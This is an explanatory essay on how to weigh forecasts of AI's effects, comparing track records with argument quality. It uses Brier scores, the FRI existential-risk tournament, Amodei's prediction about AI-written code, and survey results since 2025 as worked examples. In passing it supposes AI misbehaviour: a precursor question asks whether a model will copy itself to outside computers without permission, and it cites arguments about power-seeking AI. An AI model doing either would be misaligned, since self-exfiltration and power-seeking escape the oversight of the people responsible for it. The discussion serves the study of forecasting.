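# How to judge forecasts of AI's effects: by the argument, by the track record, and when the commentator is not technical

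## The two standards and why they conflict over AI

Economists, AI researchers, professional forecasters and many commentators publish very different predictions about how more advanced AI will affect growth, jobs, institutions and human safety. Few readers can work out the answer for themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. One common way is to check how often a forecaster has been right before. Another is to check whether the forecaster's reasoning holds up.

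The two standards often favour opposite sides on AI. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting tournaments, published the results of a long exchange about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, generalists whom tournament organisers had selected for high accuracy on earlier questions, many of them about geopolitics. The people more worried about AI were specialists with detailed accounts of how it might go wrong. The sceptics' final estimate was 0.12%, and the specialists' was about 20%. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (Dan Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sceptics had started at 0.1%, so their estimate barely changed during the exchange.

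Some of that gap exists because the institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed, so 0.12% and 20% don't show what forecasters and specialists typically think. It is still hard to know which number to take more seriously. The superforecasters' long record on settled questions includes none about the end of humanity. Although the specialists have thought about that question for years, nothing has happened yet that would show whether they think about it well.

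A forecast is a claim about the future, usually with a probability and a date. A forecaster's track record is the set of their past predictions compared with what happened, including the failures, which people usually leave out to make a bad record look good. Argument rigour is the degree to which a forecaster's premises are stated, supported and sufficient for the conclusion. The rationale is the written reasoning given for the forecast, and a long rationale can still have little rigour. Transformative AI, the subject of the boldest forecasts, is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

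### Four kinds of claim

Commentary on AI tends to mix claims about capability (what AI will be able to do), adoption (how fast people and firms will start using it), effects on the economy and society, and catastrophe. Someone can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

A public statement from July 2026 shows how easily claims about AI's capability merge with claims about its economic effects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories, and within days the list was approaching 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Its first sentence is about capability ("AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years"), and the next is already about an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Adoption has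 to connect the two, but the only trace of it is the verb "drive". The signatories also wrote "may" and "could" throughout and gave no probabilities, so almost nothing that happens by 2036 could prove them wrong, and nobody could score the statement as a forecast. Such wording is reasonable in an appeal for preparation, and the organisers were open about how little they could foresee. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that one of them, the economist Anton Korinek, described the situation as "driving in the fog".

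Separating the claims can change the probability a good deal. Suppose a commentator gives a 25% chance that by some date AI will be able to do most knowledge work, and a 25% chance that, if it can, employers will replace half their knowledge workers with it within three years. The chance of both is 25% × 25%, or about 6%. A reader who takes 25% as the chance of the job losses overstates the commentator's estimate by a factor of four.

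The kinds of claim also differ in how often their outcomes become known. Developers release new models often and testers publish the scores, so a question about whether any model will pass a certain mark on a named test by December has an answer in December, and one forecaster can answer dozens of these capability questions in a year. Forecasts of adoption can be checked against company revenues and surveys of firms, but this takes longer, and people disagree more about what counts as "using" AI. Economic effects are harder to check because statistics on output and employment arrive late, statisticians revise them, and someone then has to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates and everything else. A forecaster who predicts a transformation over ten years has to wait ten years for a single result.

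Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can hardly ever be checked against outcomes. Nobody would be left to score them if the catastrophe happened, and if it didn't, we wouldn't know until 2100, too late to help anyone choosing a policy now. Forecasters can instead ask about precursors, such as whether a model will copy itself to outside computers without permission by a given year. Those questions can be scored, but whether the precursor would lead to catastrophe still has to be judged by argument.

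Very small probabilities pose a further problem because, as Schwarz and colleagues point out, even after years of tournaments superforecasters have seen too few suitable questions to learn to tell 0.1% from 1%. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of a hundred unrelated events, and none of them happens. If the true chance of each were 1%, there would still be about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none happened. It takes roughly three hundred such questions, all resolving "no", to push that chance below 5%. A good record is therefore only weak evidence that 0.12% is right and 1% is wrong. It is somewhat stronger evidence against 20%, since a habit of giving tiny probabilities to things that happen a fifth of the time would show up quickly. That holds only if the forecaster's habits on ordinary questions carry over to this one.

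### The case for the record

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the researchers who followed him trust scored predictions because clever people can argue persuasively for almost anything, on AI or any other subject, but find it much harder to explain away a bad score. When someone has put probabilities on several hundred questions in advance, and other people have checked the results, a reader learns something about that person's judgement without having to follow their arguments.

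The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of them happened. This match between stated probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. Track records work just as well for judging AI systems. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the forecasting platform Metaculus ranks AI systems and humans on a common scale, which doesn't require settling whether the models "really" reason. In May 2026, off-the-shelf AI models were nearing the platform's crowd forecast but were still well short of its professional forecasters.

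Stricter believers in the track-record standard hold that nobody can check a commentator's claim to foresight without a long series of scored forecasts. That seems right, but requiring one would disqualify nearly everyone who writes about AI, including most of the people whose warnings or reassurances governments listen to. Some writers on AI risk answer that success at predicting benchmark scores would be a small part of the evidence about whose judgement to trust on the larger questions, perhaps a tenth or less.

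The Cosmos Institute essay itself acknowledges the method's limit. Superforecasters' calibration comes from questions with short horizons, a history of similar events, and some way of correcting course. No comparable set of predictions supports an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### The case for the argument

If a forecaster's track record can't show how reliable a forecast about AI is, we have to rely more on the argument for it. People who stress this point do so for quite different purposes.

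Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wants claims that AI will cause extinction to be backed by models. On the EconTalk podcast in May 2023, he argued that those who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case and are too ready to give the state power over a risk that is far from certain, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). He compared AI risk with climate change and COVID, for which there are models whose assumptions anyone can inspect and which researchers test against data. After some twenty years of serious discussion of AI extinction, he could find no such model, only long online essays that stack up arguments. He wanted those making the case to publish it, with peer review and "with models too".

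Critics replied that models did exist. They pointed to estimates of how much computing power transformative AI would need, simulations of how quickly AI could automate its own development, and Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe, which breaks the risk into six premises and assigns a probability to each. This reply only partly succeeds. The growth and computing models describe an economy that AI transforms but include no step in which anyone dies. Carlsmith's argument includes that step, but its inputs are judgements, so it is probably not what an economist means by a model tested against data. A better objection is that people accept judgement on other questions. Few would insist on a mathematical model of both governments before discussing the chance of a war between the United States and China.

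Cowen's demand also leaves open what to believe in the meantime. Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of going from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". The absence of a good model is as much a reason to distrust a confident 0.1% as a confident 90%. Axios reports that Cowen later signed the 2026 statement on AI and the economy. Someone can expect an economic upheaval and still find the argument for extinction unconvincing, which is a good reason to keep the two claims separate.

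Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst at the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, objects to the numbers themselves in "Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning" (2024). Landau-Taylor draws on work by forecasting researchers. Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov have studied the conditions under which pooled forecasts are useful, and predictions about the arrival of human-level AI fall far short of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, any sensible person would ask for the evidence, because "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". They conclude that governments should not rely on forecasts of AI extinction at all, but that stronger claim doesn't follow from the alien example. A number still reports a belief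 more clearly than "a serious risk" does, and it lets other people see exactly how far they disagree.

Dan Schwarz, who has worked in forecasting, complains that the best forecasters publish their numbers but not their reasoning. When fifty superforecasters assessed the origins of COVID-19, the published summary mentioned their use of base rates and scientific evidence but didn't include the base rates or the evidence. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, Schwarz was chief technology officer of Metaculus from October 2022 to August 2023, before moving to FutureSearch, a company that builds a forecasting system around visible reasons and models. Schwarz therefore has a commercial interest in the complaint, though that doesn't make it wrong.

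Schwarz and colleagues trace this to the way tournaments work. To separate skill from luck, organisers need each person to answer many questions, typically thirty to fifty, and someone facing fifty questions does best by getting each roughly right. Even in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on catastrophe, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or a little under an hour and a half each. By contrast, Schwarz spent half a day on a single, seemingly easy question about a Supreme Court case and kept improving the forecast hour after hour. Answering enough questions to build a trustworthy record leaves forecasters little time to write out arguments that others can check.

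Schwarz guesses that the superforecasters were right to find the worried specialists' arguments inadequate, but criticizes the superforecasters for having no models of their own to replace those arguments.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, goes much further and thinks superforecasters' opinions on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. Larsen would defer to people with a visibly good record in the exact domain, or to people from a field such as mathematics, where others can verify the work and only those who get things right tend to last. Larsen would also defer to someone whose arguments keep proving correct, or who is honest and much smarter than the listener. In Larsen's view, superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They have underestimated progress on benchmarks, and those Larsen has talked to were sensible but knew little about AI and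 relied on the idea that new technologies rarely cause extinction.

Larsen still counts a track record in the right domain as one test, but the right domain is hard to identify. One critic replied that forecasting AI's effects on society requires knowledge of regulation and of how technologies spread, as well as of the technology itself, and that nobody has a proven record in all of them. The same critic called the argument partly circular, because Larsen uses a personal view of AI to decide whose views of AI are worth hearing. Larsen denies this but grants that the dismissal starts from Larsen's own views, since judging whether someone's arguments are correct requires using one's own judgement. Larsen thinks the question is mostly whether to compare AI with earlier technologies or with the arrival of a new species.

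That may well be the crux for Larsen and the superforecasters, but it doesn't help an outsider much. A reader who can't yet tell a good argument about AI from a bad one can't judge forecasters by whether their arguments are correct, and would just be deferring to Larsen. That reader can still check who predicted what, and whether it happened.

It is sensible to start with a forecast's wording, because neither standard works well on a claim that could never turn out false. If a forecast is precise enough to score, the results since 2025 give some idea of who has been right about AI, and on what sort of question. The next question is how far that record applies to distant and unfamiliar events. Beyond that point, the reader has to examine the argument itself, along with the evidence on whether people who reason better also forecast better, which is less obvious than it sounds. Base rates come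 next, as a check on both a forecaster's intuitions and a neat chain of premises. Arguments from what is profitable and from how bad things could get need separate treatment, because people so often use them to support conclusions that don't follow from them. Commentators with no technical training also need separate treatment, because they may be well placed to judge adoption or institutions but badly placed to judge capability. Weighing the record against the argument comes last, when the reader knows how much of each there is.

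## Restating a forecast so that it can be scored, and scoring it

Most public predictions about AI are too vague to be checked later. A prediction can be made checkable by rewriting it as a question with a definite answer. It is better to do this before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose a reading that suits one's opinion of the forecaster.

A checkable forecast has an outcome, a measure, a place, a date and a probability, and sometimes a condition. For example, a forecaster might say that AI will soon take over customer service. The outcome could be that software settles most customer enquiries without a human, and the measure could be the share settled that way, according to a survey the forecaster names in advance. The place could be US companies with more than a thousand employees, the date the end of 2028, and the probability 70%. A forecaster who thinks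 Congress might give customers a right to speak to a person can add the condition that it passes no such law. If Congress does pass one, nobody scores the forecast.

Two people who agreed with the original remark may disagree about nearly all of these details. The choice of measure tends to cause the most trouble. If AI handles the easy enquiries, it might settle 80% of all enquiries but save only 30% of the staff's time, and either figure could be taken as the measure of "taking over customer service".

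Forecasts that say something "could" or "may" happen, as the economists' statement of July 2026 often does, can't be scored, because an event that didn't happen still could have. "Likely" is a little better because it rules out small probabilities, but one reader will take it to mean 55% and another 90%. If the event doesn't happen, the first reader will see a small error and the second a large one, and the forecaster can claim to have meant 55%.

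### Amodei's prediction about code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations about a world in which AI writes 90% of the code. He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

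That forecast gives an outcome and a date, 10 September 2025, which is six months after the talk. It doesn't give a place or a measure, so it's unclear whose code counts and how to count it, and it doesn't give a probability. Amodei had given a probability a few minutes earlier, "maybe 70 or 80 percent", but for a claim that is much harder to check, that within two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields.

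The press broadened the claim within days. Fortune (2025) reported it as 90% of "all the code produced", and in a photo caption it wrote that Amodei predicted AI would be writing all code in a year, omitting the "may".

The kindest reading is that Amodei meant his own company. The forecast would then be that by 10 September 2025 AI would write at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research about seven months after the talk, examined this version and estimated the true share at around 50%, with a minority of teams near 90%. The estimate was based on public remarks and private conversations with employees, since Anthropic hadn't published a count. Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely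 true" within Anthropic. When Benioff repeated the 90% figure, Amodei changed this to "on many teams", not uniformly.

Anthropic's later figures vary with what is counted. In January 2026 the head of its coding tool, Boris Cherny, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a share of "more than 80%" in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, company leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covered only lines merged to production that the company could trace to Claude. The tracing missed some of Claude's code.

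Claude made more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which took the figure from the company's stock-market filing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing never defines a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. If a contribution is close enough to a merged line, Amodei's prediction came true at his own company about a year after the latest date he gave. Redwood Research had expected it to take nine to fifteen months. Anthropic's count was still only "more than 80%" at fourteen months, so that forecast may also have been a little early, though gaps in the count make it hard to tell.

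On a second fair reading, the forecast covers software firms in general, and Amodei was much further off. DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, asks developers how much of their merged code AI wrote without major human rewriting. In the last quarter of 2025, just after the deadline, developers at 266 companies put the share at 22%. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gives an average of 51.9% across more than 400 companies by the second quarter of 2026. Google was well ahead of both figures but still short of 90%. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, gave the AI-generated share of new code there as 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% the following April.

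Newspaper readers probably took the forecast in its broadest sense, as covering all the code in the world, and nobody can measure that precisely enough to settle it. Researchers can search public code for traces of AI tools. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, showed any such trace in October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked at GitHub projects that began after August 2025. Where developers were using AI agents, the median share of commits (saved changes) with AI help was close to 30%, compared with about 10% in older projects.

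These searches miss a lot of AI-written code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched 180 million repositories for commits by Anthropic's coding tool and found 28,154 from its official account. Including commits with the signatures that the tool leaves in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, thirty times as many. Even that is a minimum, because some AI tools leave no trace. Still, the worldwide share could reach 90% only if there were an extraordinary amount of hidden AI code outside the companies where DX found 22%.

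The prediction missed its deadline on every fair reading, but how badly it missed depends on the reading. At Anthropic the change came a year late, whereas across companies it still hadn't come by the middle of 2026. The remark about "essentially all" of the code can't be scored because it was hedged with "may".

People also read more into the claim than it contained. *Fortune* presented it in 2025 as a prediction that could mean the loss of thousands of programming jobs, and Amodei later complained that people thought it false because Anthropic hadn't dismissed 90% of its engineers. Infobae reports that the company's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI did write 90% of code, engineers would get less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A forecast about jobs or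 productivity needs to be restated and scored separately.

### The Brier score

The most common score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. It takes the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares the gap between them:

score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is their average score over all their questions. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so one miss adds as much to the total as 81 hits. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25, which is a convenient baseline for knowing nothing. Always saying 90% beats that baseline only if more than 70% of the events happen.

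Amodei attached no probability to his prediction, so its score depends heavily on the one other people guess for him. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to mean that the middle of his range was about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance by six months. The miss would then score 0.65² ≈ 0.42. If Amodei was 90% sure, it would score 0.81.

He could have avoided this, and got some credit for the direction of the change, by giving probabilities for several dates. If he had said 65% by September 2025 and 90% by September 2026, for Anthropic alone, he would have scored 0.42 and then 0.01, an average of about 0.22. A forecaster who had put 10% on both dates would have scored 0.01 and then 0.81, an average of 0.41. A single deadline doesn't let us distinguish a forecaster who is early from one who is wrong about the direction of the change.

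The reason for squaring the gap is that it leaves forecasters nothing to gain by exaggerating or hedging. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so honesty gives the best expected score. The other term, p(1 − p), depends on the question and not on the forecaster. It is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. Two equally good forecasters can therefore have very different average scores because they answered different questions, so raw Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same ones.

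Calibration needs a separate check at each level of probability, and this takes more forecasts than people expect. If seven out of ten predictions made at 90% come true, the forecaster looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated one would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose a fifth of the events on a list will happen. Someone who gives every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. A better-informed forecaster might be able to split the list into a half where 35% will happen and a half where 5% will, and assign those probabilities. That forecaster is equally well calibrated and scores about 0.14, so the extra knowledge improves the score only slightly.

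### Comparing with simple guesses

A good test of a forecaster is whether they did better than two guesses that anyone could make without thinking: that nothing will change, and that the recent trend will continue. Beating 50% is a weaker test, because it is too easy in a field that moves quickly.

At Anthropic, Amodei's prediction was slightly more accurate than a guess of no change, but for companies in general it was much less accurate. A no-change guess in March 2025 would have kept Anthropic's share in the low single digits. Against Redwood Research's estimate of 50% that autumn, that guess was about 47 points too low and Amodei's prediction was about 40 points too high. For companies in general, his prediction was 68 points too high, while a no-change guess could have been at most 22 points too low.

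A trend can be extrapolated in more than one way. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. If that is about a year's growth, a straight line gives roughly 62% for April 2026, while doubling every year gives 71%, which is close to the 75% that Pichai announced. A forecaster who had said 68% would beat the straight line but lose to the doubling trend, so whoever scores the forecast should choose between them beforehand.

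Sometimes neither guess is close. DX's average rose from 22% at the end of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, so the trend pointed to about 33% for the next quarter, but the result was 51.9%. The sample of companies changed, which may explain some of the jump. Even so, anyone who forecast 45% that spring showed real insight, and a scorer who checked only whether they hit the number would have marked them wrong.

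### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and average 0.18 and 0.21. The gap is 0.03, and it could easily be luck. On any single question the difference between their scores jumps about, and a standard deviation of 0.2 is a reasonable figure for it. The uncertainty in the average difference is then 0.2/√n after n questions. For the gap to be twice that uncertainty, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously, it takes

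n ≈ (2 × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 178 questions

Even 178 questions may be too few. If the better forecaster's true advantage is 0.03, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, and so too small for a clear result. A four-in-five chance of a clear result requires about 350 questions. Hardly any commentator on AI has made that many scorable predictions, and someone who publishes ten a year would need about 35 years.

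The calculation also assumes that the questions are separate tests of judgement, which questions about AI often aren't. If someone forecasts twenty benchmark results for the same December, one unusually strong model in November can push all twenty up together, and the forecaster has really made one bet on the pace of progress. When every pair of questions has a correlation r, n of them carry as much information as

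n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With twenty questions and a correlation of 0.3 this is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, because the formula never rises above 1/r, which here is 3.3, even for a thousand questions. To collect the equivalent of 178 independent questions in batches like these, a forecaster would need about sixty batches, or 1,200 questions, on subjects or periods different enough that the batches didn't move together.

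These numbers can be compared with an older analysis by Metaculus staff, which scored forecasts on all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions in the site's AI categories. The questions had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The community's median forecast had an average score of 0.207. A second version, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, averaged 0.182.

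The staff were answering a claim that the platform's AI forecasts were "near chance", which relied on a score of 0.237 from a small subset of the questions. The choice of questions alone had moved the score most of the way from 0.207 to 0.25, the score of a forecaster who knows nothing. The staff pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%. In their simulations, such a forecaster scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

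This is correct, but it doesn't quite answer the criticism, since a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities all sit near 50% really is near chance. A more useful question is whether the community's score of 0.207 is clearly better than 0.25. If the difference again has a standard deviation of about 0.2 per question, its uncertainty over 64 questions is 0.025. The community's lead of 0.043 is 1.7 times that uncertainty, which is encouraging but short of the usual threshold of about 2. The weighted version's lead of 0.068 passes the threshold, at 2.7 times. Any correlation between the questions would weaken both results. The community probably did know something about AI's near future, but 64 questions were barely enough to show it.

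Metaculus's results looked stronger on 88 questions that asked for a quantity or a date. The score for these questions works like an average of Brier scores over every possible cut-off ("will it be below 10? below 11?"). The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a baseline that spreads probability evenly over the whole allowed range. That baseline is very easy to beat, because few people asked when something will happen think that next year and the last year on the scale are equally likely. A no-change or trend forecast would have been a fairer test.

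### What a hit rate leaves out

Many forecasters publish a simple count of hits and misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does this more openly than most. Each report ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following report grades them, quoting the original wording and giving a reason for each verdict. By its own count, 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 were hits (48%), 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

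It is hard to say whether 48% is good. If partial hits count as failures, someone who answered "no" to all 69 predictions would have been right 36 times, or 52%, which is slightly better than the team's record and requires no knowledge of AI. The team similarly says that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing", and it deliberately chooses events that seem improbable, such as a particular acquisition collapsing.

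The count includes no probabilities, either from the team or from anyone else to compare with, so it is consistent with very different levels of skill. Suppose informed outsiders had given each prediction a 20% chance. With 33 hits and 36 failures, their average Brier score would have been 0.33 (lower is better), and the team could have beaten them easily by saying 50% each time, which scores 0.25. If the outsiders had also said 50%, the same 33 hits would show no skill. If the team had been 90% sure of everything it published, its average would have been 0.43, much worse than if it had said 50% each time.

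The success rate also depends on how partial hits are counted. For the 2025 predictions the team recorded 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, which gives 20%, 45% or 70% if partials get no credit, half credit or full credit. The team warns readers to be suspicious of its partials because it grades itself. It also reports doing better on industry (75%, with half credit) than on geopolitics or investment (38% each), but those two weaker areas had only four graded predictions each, so changing a single verdict could move either figure by up to 25 points.

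Its remark that the misses were mostly about timing is more informative. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an open part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

Forecasters grade themselves less reliably when their predictions are vague. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced "about as I expected", with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That may be a fair comment on the general direction of AI, but an allowance of a year or two would make almost any prediction with a six-month deadline count as a success. It is safer for someone with no stake in the result to do the grading, using rules set before the deadline.

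Cherry-picking can make forecasters look better or worse than they are. Someone who makes thirty predictions and later mentions only the ten that came true appears to have a perfect record. Critics can likewise mention only the failures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard for the AI predictions its makers call the "loudest". By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions and counted one success, with Amodei's 90% among the misses. It dates and links its evidence, which most critics don't do. But loud predictions tend to be extreme, and extreme predictions usually fail, so the result is weak evidence about people who make quieter forecasts. One success in five is also consistent with a true success rate of anything from under 1% to about 70%.

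Easy questions and weak opponents can make a forecaster look better than they are, even when all the scores are correct. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, makes this complaint in *Not So Fast* about the Forecasting Research Institute's claim that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human scores dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while the AI models kept improving. Many of the questions concerned regular data series such as interest rates and temperatures. One earlier model's forecasts had almost exactly matched the prediction-market prices it was given, with a correlation of 0.994.

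Good Judgment has a business reason to object, but its points are easy to check and mostly sound. A forecast copied from a market may be accurate without showing that the copier has good judgement. "Statistically indistinguishable" can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or only that they have answered too few questions to reveal a difference.

Some forecasts also change what happens. A chief executive who predicts that AI will write 90% of the code can encourage staff to use it for everything. Redwood Research suspected that some of Anthropic's figure came from employees using Claude as much as possible to learn what it could do. DX lists company mandates among the causes of the sharp rise in 2026, and Semafor reports that Meta had set a target similar to Google's level. Once firms make the share of AI-written code a goal, it becomes easier to predict and less useful as a sign of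 what AI can do.

A warning can prevent the outcome it forecasts. If governments prepare for large job losses and the losses turn out small, the forecasters will look wrong even if their warning prevented the damage. They can protect themselves by making two forecasts, one assuming governments act and one assuming they don't. Only the forecast for the case that happens can be scored, so people can still disagree about whether the other was right.

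## How forecasts of AI progress have scored since 2025

Many forecasts about AI have reached their target dates since 2025, so we can compare the people who made them. Most forecasters grade themselves, so the cleanest test is a survey whose organisers wrote the questions and determined the correct answers.

### The AI Digest survey

In December 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and few had more than five years' experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The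 survey therefore mostly tests the forecasts of people who expect a lot from AI soon.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
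| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and on four of the five benchmarks it was far better than a guess of no change. On SWE-Bench Verified it was only slightly better, 7 points too high where a guess of no change would have been 9 points too low. The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Judging by the few dozen people who gave reasons, many forecasters called the test hard without extending its past trend, and some expected companies not to publish high hacking scores.

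The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave forecasters a starting figure based on OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as high. The remaining factor of 1.4 was the forecasters' own error, because they expected revenue to grow by a factor of about 3.4 and it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

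The forecasters' prediction for public concern missed by nearly 1.4 percentage points, while a prediction of no change would have missed by about 0.2.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much. On weapons, respondents rightly doubted that models would invent new threats, but underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

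Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. So a year of benchmark results gives no reason to prefer either group's view of 2030. Some people who expect slow change also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but doubt that the scores mean much.

### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

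Forecasts that ran beyond 2025 were mostly too cautious. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Amodei's prediction about code at Anthropic fits that pattern, but allowing a forecast up to three times its stated period is generous.

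Many of Todd's figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most members expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the panel's averages, and AI reached 53% a year before that date.

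The panel's forecasts were also too low on measures closer to practical use. Most members expected AI to be helping with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Surprisingly, the AI Digest respondents did much better at forecasting FrontierMath scores. Their median forecast was 40% by the end of 2025, and they made it months before Todd and the panel gave lower numbers for a date a year later. They may have understood the trend better, or they may just be people who usually expect fast progress, in a year when progress was fast.

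Todd attributes the low forecasts mainly to a change in the trend. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. This makes the panel's many misses less damning than they look, since most follow from a single mistake about pace.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

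Some of Todd's forecasts were too low, but Todd's median for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, now looks too high. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

### Cotra's ten predictions

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, Cotra reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that those forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low on revenue ($17 billion). Cotra also made ten new predictions in the post about tasks that AI might do by the end of 2026. Five had a probability of about 80% and five harder ones about 20%, so if the probabilities are well calibrated, about four of the first set and one of the second should come true.

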